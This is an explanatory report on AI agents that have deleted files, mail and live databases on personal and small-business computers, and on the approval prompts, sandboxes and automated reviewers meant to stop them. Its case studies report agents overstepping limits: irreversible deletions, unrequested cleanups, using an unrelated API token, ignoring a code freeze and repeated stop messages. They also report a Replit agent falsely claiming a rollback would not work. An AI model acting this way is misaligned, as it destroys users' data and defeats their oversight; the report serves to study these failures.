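# AI Agents on Personal and Small-Business Computers: Damage, and Whether a Person Should Approve System Changes

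## How an AI agent changes things on a computer, and when it asks first

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer without a person spelling out each step. The best-known agents began as tools for programmers: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. People also use them for data analysis, system administration and everyday computing, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that misuse file access. These agents work directly on the owner's files and can do most of what the owner can do with them. Some have deleted home folders, wiped drives and destroyed company databases. The damage has started a dispute about whether the safeguard should be a person who approves dangerous actions, a second AI model that reviews them, or a barrier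 around the agent together with a way to undo its changes.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop starts an agent in the folder that holds the shop's website and types "clear the project's cache". A cache is a store of temporary files that programs can rebuild, so what the owner intends is harmless.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access the disk itself. A program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it proposes. The harness passes the user's request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. Some tools read, edit or search files, and another runs shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the operating system to do something. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compare, only Cursor lists a dedicated tool for deleting a file. To delete something, the model will therefore probably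 use the shell and propose a command like `rm -r .cache`, which removes that folder and everything in it.

The harness then compares the proposal with its stored rules. A rule may block the command, allow it, or require an approval prompt, a message that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. The model has no part in this check. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the harness, enforces the rules, and instructions to the model "don't change what Claude Code allows". So typing "never delete anything without asking" into the chat influences what the model will propose but doesn't create a rule.

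If the command passes, it runs with the same rights as if the owner had typed it. Files deleted with `rm` do not go to the recycle bin. The command's output goes back to the model, which proposes the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or the owner stops it. A session can run to hundreds of rounds.

A small difference in a command can greatly change what it deletes. The model might instead write `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"/*`, where CACHE_DIR is a variable that should hold the folder's location. If the variable has not been set, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command deletes everything on the disk that the owner has permission to delete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not automatically approve commands with this pattern in any of its settings, although a user can switch off the prompt for them in the most permissive one.

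One complication of longer tasks is delegation. An agent can hand part of its work to sub-agents, which are further copies of a model, each with its own instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. If the main agent turned "clear the project's cache" into "clear all caches on this machine", the sub-agent would have no sign that the user had asked for less. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction at the moment of delegation, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice.

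An agent can also lose a user's instructions during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary may omit an early instruction, such as "leave the photos folder alone." Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this, because the instruction is no longer there to follow. The automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person, has the same weakness. Claude Code's reviewer rereads the conversation at each check for limits the user has stated, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them and advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

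### Irreversible actions and system-level changes

An action is irreversible if the user cannot undo its effect with what they have available. Dragging a letter to the recycle bin is reversible, but emptying the bin or deleting the letter with `rm` is irreversible unless a copy exists somewhere else. Saving new text over the only version of a file, sending an email, and leaking a password are also irreversible. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the circumstances as much as on the action itself. If `rm` deletes ten years of photographs, a user with last night's backup can restore them in an hour, while a user without a copy loses them. The command is the same in both cases, so its text does not show whether the files can be recovered.

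A system-level change is a change to a computer's settings, installed software, permissions, disks or start-up. If an agent garbles a document, the owner loses only that document, but if it garbles a file that the computer reads while starting, the computer may not start, and then the owner can't use the agent or the usual repair tools either. These files often look ordinary, and some are short text files in the owner's home folder that any program with the owner's rights can edit.

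System-level changes and irreversible changes overlap only in part. Reformatting a disk is both. Changing the screen resolution is a system-level change that a user can reverse in seconds, while deleting the only copy of a thesis is irreversible but leaves the system working normally.

### The three usual guardrails

Harnesses limit agents in three ways, which Zhong and colleagues separate clearly.

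The simplest safeguard is a set of rules on the built-in file tools. The harness carries out each read or edit itself, so it can check the file's location and then allow the access, refuse it or ask the user. These rules don't restrict shell commands, because other programs carry those out.

Harnesses filter shell commands by their text. Built-in rules mark commands as safe, forbidden or needing a prompt for approval. The same study counted about 150 of these rules in Claude Code, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and none in Cursor. Users can add their own, including allow rules, which are stored settings that let a whole class of commands run without a prompt. Because a filter matches only text, it can miss other commands that have the same effect. A rule against `rm` does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same file.

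A sandbox instead enforces limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, however the model phrases a deletion. Codex relies heavily on one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard version lets commands write only in the current workspace (the project folder plus temporary directories) and gives them no network access. Within the workspace, Codex also keeps the `.git` folder read-only. That folder holds the project's history in Git, the version-control program most developers use, so the agent can't alter the record needed to restore older versions, even when it can change the files themselves.

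A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, which in the shop owner's case is the whole website. Legitimate work also often needs to reach outside the sandbox, for example to install a program. Most harnesses with a sandbox then offer to run the command outside it, and a person again has to decide at a prompt whether to allow it.

Sandboxes also arrived late on some machines. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything unrestricted. By November 2026, Codex enforced limits on file and network access on Windows, macOS and Linux (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

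### From asking every time to full access

In addition to the guardrails, a setting determines how often the agent stops to ask. Claude Code has the most modes, and the cache request shows how they differ. In Manual mode, the owner gets a prompt before the agent deletes the folder. The mode that accepts edits automatically deletes it without a prompt, because Anthropic includes `rm` inside the project folder among the ordinary file operations this mode approves. In auto mode, the automated reviewer decides on shell commands that no rule has already settled. Another mode refuses everything that would otherwise need a prompt, which suits unattended jobs. The most permissive is a full-access mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts or isolation. Anthropic's version, `bypassPermissions`, removes the prompts and leaves isolation up to the user.

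Codex has fewer permission levels than Claude Code, and their names can mislead someone used to Claude Code. "Ask for approval" lets Codex edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace without asking, although the name sounds like Manual mode. Codex stops to ask only when it needs the internet or a file outside the workspace. It could delete the cache folder without a prompt unless one of the command filters caught the deletion. Auto-review keeps the same boundary and sends requests to cross it to a second model. Full access removes both the boundary and the approval requests, and OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of a help page that covers its desktop app, quotes the warning users see, that the setting "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

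Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how many Claude Code users had loosened the careful settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that permits every Python command, for instance, permits whatever a Python program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for a new default, and they describe people comfortable with a command line, so they may not apply to someone using a desktop app at home. They do show that for a large share of users, Claude Code no longer reliably asked first, even though that was the nominal setting.

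### Defaults in late 2026

That new default is the biggest recent change. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. More recent versions extend this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the same three plans would also default to auto mode the next week, extending the automated reviewer well beyond programmers.

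OpenAI has kept the person as the default reviewer. In its desktop app, automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings, and OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Codex used to offer a stricter policy, "untrusted", which let only known-safe read operations run without a prompt. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this policy was retired by the end of August and that the workspace sandbox is still the default.

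Copilot's approach falls between those of the two companies. If the user selects its "assisted" setting, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 26 October, a model approves requests that are clearly safe and sends all others to the user.

The comparison by Zhong and colleagues describes Cursor and Gemini CLI as they were in 2026. These products change often, so some details may be out of date. The table compares the default settings.

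| Product | File edits with built-in tools | Shell commands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run inside the project folder; the automated reviewer decides elsewhere | The automated reviewer decides, apart from read-only commands and those a rule covers | Anthropic |
| Codex | Run inside the workspace; the user decides elsewhere | Run in a sandbox; the user decides on anything beyond it | OpenAI |
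| Cursor | Run inside and outside the project folder | Run in a sandbox; the user decides on a rerun without it | Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | The user decides inside the project folder; the harness refuses elsewhere | Command filters apply; the sandbox is off until the user turns it on | Zhong and colleagues |
| Copilot in VS Code | The user decides inside the project folder; the harness refuses elsewhere | Command filters apply; the sandbox is off until the user turns it on | Zhong and colleagues |

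*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen used approval prompts, and 16 let users limit what the agent could reach. The survey concluded that no deployed product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code's default now comes close to doing so for many actions, although fixed rules still apply and the prompts return after a run of blocked actions.

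### What is different at home and in a small firm

Large organisations have someone other than the user to set the limits. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it delayed the change for Enterprise customers so their administrators had time to review it, and those administrators can still turn auto mode off for everyone. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual mode. On a home computer, the same person gives the agent its task, administers the machine and answers the prompts. Windows and macOS require a password or confirmation before many system-level changes, but the same person answers those prompts too, often in the middle of the same task.

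Limiting an agent to the project folder also gives less protection on a home computer. A programmer's folder usually holds one project, but a self-employed bookkeeper may keep client accounts, tax returns and family photographs together in the Documents folder and start the agent there. The sandbox then allows the agent to delete any of them.

Programmers' tools rely on version control for recovery, because it records earlier states of a project's files. Anthropic says it lets edits inside the project through without review partly because the user can inspect them afterwards using version control. Similarly, OpenAI recommends that Codex start in read-only mode in folders without version control. Hardly any folder of invoices or holiday pictures has version control, and many households and small firms have no backup either. On those machines, a deletion that a developer could reverse with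 one command is permanent.

A small firm can face a company's risks while using its computers the way a household does. The same laptop may hold family photographs and the passwords to the live online shop and its customer database. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems like these. In a one-person business, the reviewer is the owner, who may have started using an agent because the commands were unfamiliar.

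## Files and mail deleted on personal computers

Most of the agents that have deleted people's files were doing routine tasks, such as clearing a cache, making a backup or correcting page numbers. The public knows about these deletions mainly from people who lost files and posted about it on Reddit, X or a company's forum, and few of their accounts have been independently verified. The loss is usually easier to believe than the explanation, which often comes from the agent. When the user asks what went wrong, the agent writes a plausible answer based on the text of the session. Only the harness's record of the commands can confirm that answer, and users rarely publish the full record.

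### Deletions aimed at the wrong folder

In late 2025 a photographer and graphic designer in Greece was using Google Antigravity, a program for writing software with an agent, to build a small program that would sort his pictures by rating. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M and describes him as knowing a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript but not being a developer. His app's server needed a restart, which meant emptying its cache first, and he asked the agent to do that. Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking the user.

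The agent ran a deletion command on the root of the D: drive, the top-level folder that contains all the others, instead of on the project's folder. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the command included the `/q` ("quiet") flag, which turns off the confirmation Windows normally asks for before it deletes a whole tree of folders. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the recovery program Recuva could not restore the developer's media. Most of the deleted files were already on another drive, however, so he lost less than the headlines suggested.

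This is one of the better-documented cases. Tassos published an 11-minute video of the damage and answered The Register's questions, and Google said it was investigating. He accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he also pointed out that nothing during setup had suggested making a backup or using an isolated environment. In its apology, the agent said the command appeared to have run on the root of the drive, but it did not explain why the path was wrong.

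Another Antigravity user lost a system drive on 21 July 2026 and described it on Google's developer forum under the heading *CRITICAL BUG*. The agent had been downloading scientific journals for hours when one download failed. The user told it to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session, and start again. The agent reported that it then ran `rmdir /s /q \`, presumably with a backslash where a folder's location should have been. In Windows, a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive, so the command deleted whatever it could on C:, including parts of Windows. The user first reported losing decades of files, then wrote in the same thread that most of them had been recovered from cloud storage, although Windows had to be completely reinstalled.

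The permission setting in that case is unclear. The user first blamed automatic execution, which was supposedly on by default. In a later post, the user wrote that frequent approval prompts had conditioned them to click "approve". Another forum member replied that Antigravity does ask before it runs a terminal command. The user may therefore have approved the command that wiped the drive.

The most widely read case involved Codex. On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Matt Shumer, an investor who also runs OthersideAI, lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex was running in Ultra, a high-autonomy mode, when a sub-agent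 assigned to review worked out the value of `$HOME` incorrectly and ran `rm -rf` on the home folder. Shumer stopped it partway, but the entry does not record how much he recovered.

Joey Kudish, a developer, reported a similar loss within days. By his account, Sol completed the task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. He later restored the files from backups. A third developer lost a company database.

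OpenAI confirmed the pattern on 16 July or shortly before. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that the company had looked into "a handful of reports" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran in full-access mode with neither the sandbox nor the automated reviewer switched on. The model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then deleted `$HOME` itself, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

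`$HOME` is a variable holding the location of the user's home folder, where programs look for their settings and store files. A developer who wants to test a program without disturbing the real settings can point `$HOME` to an empty scratch folder, run the test, and then delete the folder. This works as long as `$HOME` keeps its new value. Sottiaux's post does not explain why it didn't. One common cause of such failures is that many harnesses start a fresh shell for each command, and a variable set in one shell does not carry over to the next. An agent could set `$HOME` to `/tmp/test` in one command and run `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a later one. Each command looks sensible on its own, but by the time the second runs, `$HOME` again means the folder with the owner's documents and photographs.

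Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also applies this explanation to Shumer's loss. It fits, except that the command in his case contained the home folder's full path. The wrong substitution therefore happened before the command ran, and anyone reading the command before approving it could have seen which folder it would delete.

Sottiaux added that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in full-access mode, and that it happened "extremely rarely". Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes his remedies: a change to the developer message (standing instructions to the model), more guidance towards the safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short secondary report, says OpenAI had patched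 the fault by 20 August.

Vaughan (2026) went further than Sottiaux in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writing that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in force. This claim covers a small number of public reports from about the first week, and Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for exceptions. Still, one would expect this pattern, because the standard sandbox would stop a command from deleting a home folder unless the user had started Codex there.

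An OpenAI model earlier than Sol also made this kind of error. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking "GPT Codex 5.4" to delete the unnecessary files in a project directory. Codex began deleting the C: drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared about files Codex lacked permission to delete, after about 700 GB had been deleted. Windows needed repair, and the student was waiting for an external disk before trying to recover anything. The post does not include the command, so the exact mistake is unknown.

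Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has also reportedly deleted a home folder. In August 2026 a Reddit user asked it to back up a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* attributes the error to a difference in how two systems write the same path. The agent seems to have been working in a Unix-style shell, where the Windows folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. It expected the Windows spelling, mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on the user's profile, which holds the account's documents, desktop and settings. It told the user, "Sorry, typo." The account rests on one pseudonymous post, and the permission setting and the extent of any recovery are unclear.

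In another August case, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The cause was a variable collision, in which two parts of a program used the same name for different things. Anthropic's harness had automatically switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the collision, and the switch may have contributed.

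### Misreading how the disk is laid out

In September 2026 a developer set Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but during a job that involved rebuilding a test environment, the agent deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds. The developer had reportedly told it to modify only the copy and leave the original alone.

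The cause was a Windows feature called a junction, which looks like a folder but points to another folder where the files are actually stored. Deleting a junction itself leaves those files alone, but deleting the files that appear inside it deletes the originals. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them out of the test environment into the working files. It may have followed its instructions as far as the folder names showed, because each file it deleted could have appeared to be inside the copy.

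The deletion ran at roughly 470 files a second, so a person watching the screen could have saved only part of the project. It also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, so the history that might have restored the files was lost too. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for keeping no remote copy. The evidence is thin, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has independently verified it. The permission setting is unclear. The mechanism is at least plausible, since junctions have this effect on any program that follows them without checking.

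In an earlier case, from 2025, Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files by overwriting them while trying to move them into a new folder. The folder had not been created, but the agent continued as if it had. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command treats its name as a new name for the file. Each file was therefore given the same name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived. Overwritten files don't go to the Recycle Bin, so recovery depends on a copy elsewhere. This is also a user's own account. Checking that the folder existed before moving the first file would have prevented the loss.

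### A syllabus deleted over lunch

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message in which the agent reported deleting his final syllabus for the current term and a set of class notes from 2023.

The agent had barely begun the job Baude had given it. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report, the agent's message listed one wrong reference, around pages 484 and 485, and the agent acknowledged that it had not made the edits. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that the agent reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it. The agent had not tried to repair the damage, and it asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude restored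 everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers.

Nobody has published the command the agent ran. The Claude model and the app are also unknown, so the permission setting is too. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes a message in which the agent attributes the error to its own "carelessness", which doesn't explain it. Sina's version of the message places the lost class notes in the top-level folder. A plausible guess is that the agent made working copies of the documents to check the page numbers, then deleted too much when it removed them. The loss is well attested, because Baude is a named academic who posted a screenshot of the agent's message. The articles in several languages add little confirmation, since they are all based on his post.

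The deleted notes and syllabus were ordinary documents in an ordinary folder. A command filter could not have flagged them as dangerous to delete, because a file's name doesn't show that a professor is teaching from it this term.

### A lost instruction

The remaining case involves email, and its cause is better understood than the cause of Baude's. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

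That sentence was her safeguard, and it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation that its size triggered compaction and that the resulting summary left out her instruction. After that, the agent was handling the inbox without any instruction to wait.

The screenshot Yue posted shows the shell commands as they ran. One includes the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Another comment describes repeating the process until everything old was gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was happening. Over the next three minutes she sent increasingly urgent messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini to stop it there. By that point it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's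 *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

She could probably get the mail back, because the comments refer to moving it to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. The screenshot shows the commands and her messages, which makes this case better documented than most. The link to compaction is her own diagnosis, but it agrees with what Zhong and colleagues and Anthropic have written about instructions disappearing from long sessions.

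### Whether an approval prompt would have appeared

None of these cases involved an attacker, and none of the users had asked the agent to delete anything they valued. People who got their files back recovered them from copies the command could not reach, on a second drive, in a backup or with a cloud service. The developer in the junction case kept the project's history on the same disk as the project and lost both.

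The cases differ more in how much an approval prompt could have helped. The table shows whether each agent had to ask before the damaging action and what its user would have seen in a prompt.

| Case | Did the agent have to ask? | What a prompt would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, D: drive | No, Turbo mode was on | A deletion aimed at the root of D: |
| Antigravity, C: drive | Disputed; the user may have approved it | `rmdir /s /q \`, with no folder named |
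| Codex, Shumer's Mac | No, full-access mode was on | `rm -rf` and the full location of his home folder |
| Claude Opus 5, backup | Unclear | `rm -rf` on the user's profile, in Unix spelling |
| Claude Code, junctions | Unclear | Probably a deletion inside the test copy |
| Gemini CLI, moved files | Unclear | A move into a folder with a sensible name |
| Claude, Baude's notes | Unclear | Unknown |
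| OpenClaw, Yue's email | No, only her chat message required it | A comment about trashing everything in the inbox |

An approval prompt would have had the best chance of preventing the deletion in Shumer's case and the D: drive case. Both users had turned prompts off, and both commands named a target that was obviously wrong to anyone who could read the command, though Tassos might not have been able to. To spot the mistake, the user who asked Opus 5 for a backup would have had to know that `/c/Users/` and `C:\Users\` are the same place, which the agent itself got wrong.

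In the junction and Gemini CLI cases, even a careful user would probably have clicked "approve", because the prompt would have matched the user's request and the danger came from the state of the disk, which the text of a command does not show.

If Baude's agent had needed approval to delete files, the request would have waited until he came back from lunch. His files would have been safe in the meantime, but the work on the page numbers would also have been delayed. People give agents this kind of chore so that they can leave the room, and a setting that stops for every deletion takes away part of that benefit.

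Yue wanted her agent to ask for approval and believed it would. A rule in the harness would have survived compaction. OpenAI documents such a rule for Codex, which always requires approval when a connected app labels an action as destructive. That rule would not have applied to Yue's agent, which deleted the mail through shell commands that carry no such label. Codex's standard setting would still have stopped those commands because they needed internet access.

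Users have also had practical reasons to switch approval prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, until April 2026, Codex had a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode that removed oversight, but no mode in between. One Windows user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had chosen full access because Codex could not create files inside the sandbox without running Python scripts. When the desktop icons disappeared, the user assumed it was a display bug and restarted the computer. About 240 GB of files were gone from the D: drive.

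## Business data lost and systems left broken

Since July 2025, agents have also deleted live databases at several small businesses. Two owners got everything back only because their cloud provider had kept a copy they couldn't see.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the firm's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

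The agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a long password that lets a program give commands to an online service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, the live one customers were using. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

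When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the fact, like the apologies in the home-computer cases.

One request was enough partly because the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Railway's token page did not make clear which to choose, and the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. By this account, Crane was wrong to complain that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. But none of the token types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of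 operation, such as managing domains. Managing the live site's domains would probably have required a token with access to the live environment, so even a narrower token might have allowed the deletion.

When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, in case they changed their mind, but it erased the volume immediately if a program sent the request. Automated scripts had relied on immediate erasure for years, and the agent's request looked just like theirs.

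The backups disappeared with the database. Railway stored them in the same volume, and Crane quotes its documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab writes more cautiously that the old deletion route made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps copies for disaster recovery at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

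On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the firms were working again from the three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their data, and Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway recovered it within days, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS is back up "with all their data". The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane's widely read post suggested, but the firms still lost a weekend to emergency work.

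Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company then applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to reconsider how it presents token permissions. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply to a customer, sungkhum, confirmed the 48-hour delay, while other users were still asking for tokens with narrower permissions.

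Crane's post mentions no response from Cursor to this deletion. He criticises the company for advertising guardrails against destructive commands, and cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 that Plan Mode, which should keep an agent from changing anything, had a critical bug. He also believes the agent broke Cursor's standing instructions. But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule to deleting a volume too, but nothing in the harness enforced it for either kind of command.

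TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, also criticised PocketOS for leaving the token among its files. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. That explains the mistake but doesn't fully excuse it, since even a token that could only change domains could have taken the live site offline.

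Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. An approval prompt would have shown a web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning `3d2c42fb`. A person reading it could have seen that the agent was about to delete something during a task that called for no deletion. That was reason enough to refuse, even without being able to tell from the ID that the volume was the live one.

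### Three more live databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, an online service where users build applications by describing them to an agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, records that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

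The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking the live system. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Masad also publicly promised Lemkin a refund.

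The DataTalks.Club case casts more doubt on the idea that a person's approval would have prevented these losses, because the owner agreed to the destructive command. Alexey Grigorev runs the site by himself and offers free data engineering courses on it. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a second website on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Terraform creates and removes cloud servers according to a written plan. It lists everything it has created in a state file, and its `destroy` command removes everything on that list.

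Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing system and began creating all of it again. He stopped Terraform and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling the agent not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to the archive. Grigorev did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the live system.

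The agent then suggested that `terraform destroy` would be simpler than removing the items one at a time. Claude Code's approval prompts were off, but the suggestion appeared in the chat, and Grigorev thought it made sense. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he writes only that he didn't stop the agent. The command would have been safe a minute earlier, but now it removed the database, the network and the load balancers that pass visitors' requests to the servers, along with 2.5 years of students' homework and projects.

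Grigorev teaches Terraform and would have understood a prompt that said `terraform destroy`, but he did not know that the state file had changed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of agent incidents, classes the case as "wrong target", its category for actions on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. To catch the error at a prompt, he would have needed to see the names of the resources about to be destroyed.

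Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database. Amazon still had one snapshot that did not appear in his account. He upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill, heard back in 40 minutes, and got the database back 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, which had advised him at the start to keep the two projects separate.

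Bruno Lemos, the developer who lost a database to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, had asked for seed data, made-up records for trying out a program on his own computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests, and their clean-up step executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. This command empties the table of users and every table that refers to it. It would have been routine on a test database, but the project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one.

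Whoever wrote that setting made the mistake before the agent ran the tests, and a person running them could have emptied the same tables. If the clean-up was part of the test suite, as it usually is, an approval prompt would have shown only a request to run the tests, which few developers would refuse.

### The Swedish television series

Reports in October 2026 attributed a television company's data loss to an AI agent, probably wrongly. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, a month before its premiere because the finished edit was lost. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had let an AI agent into the server and that it had deleted the whole project, many hundreds of days' work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, "TV4 postpones premiere"). At that stage TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew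 nothing about AI.

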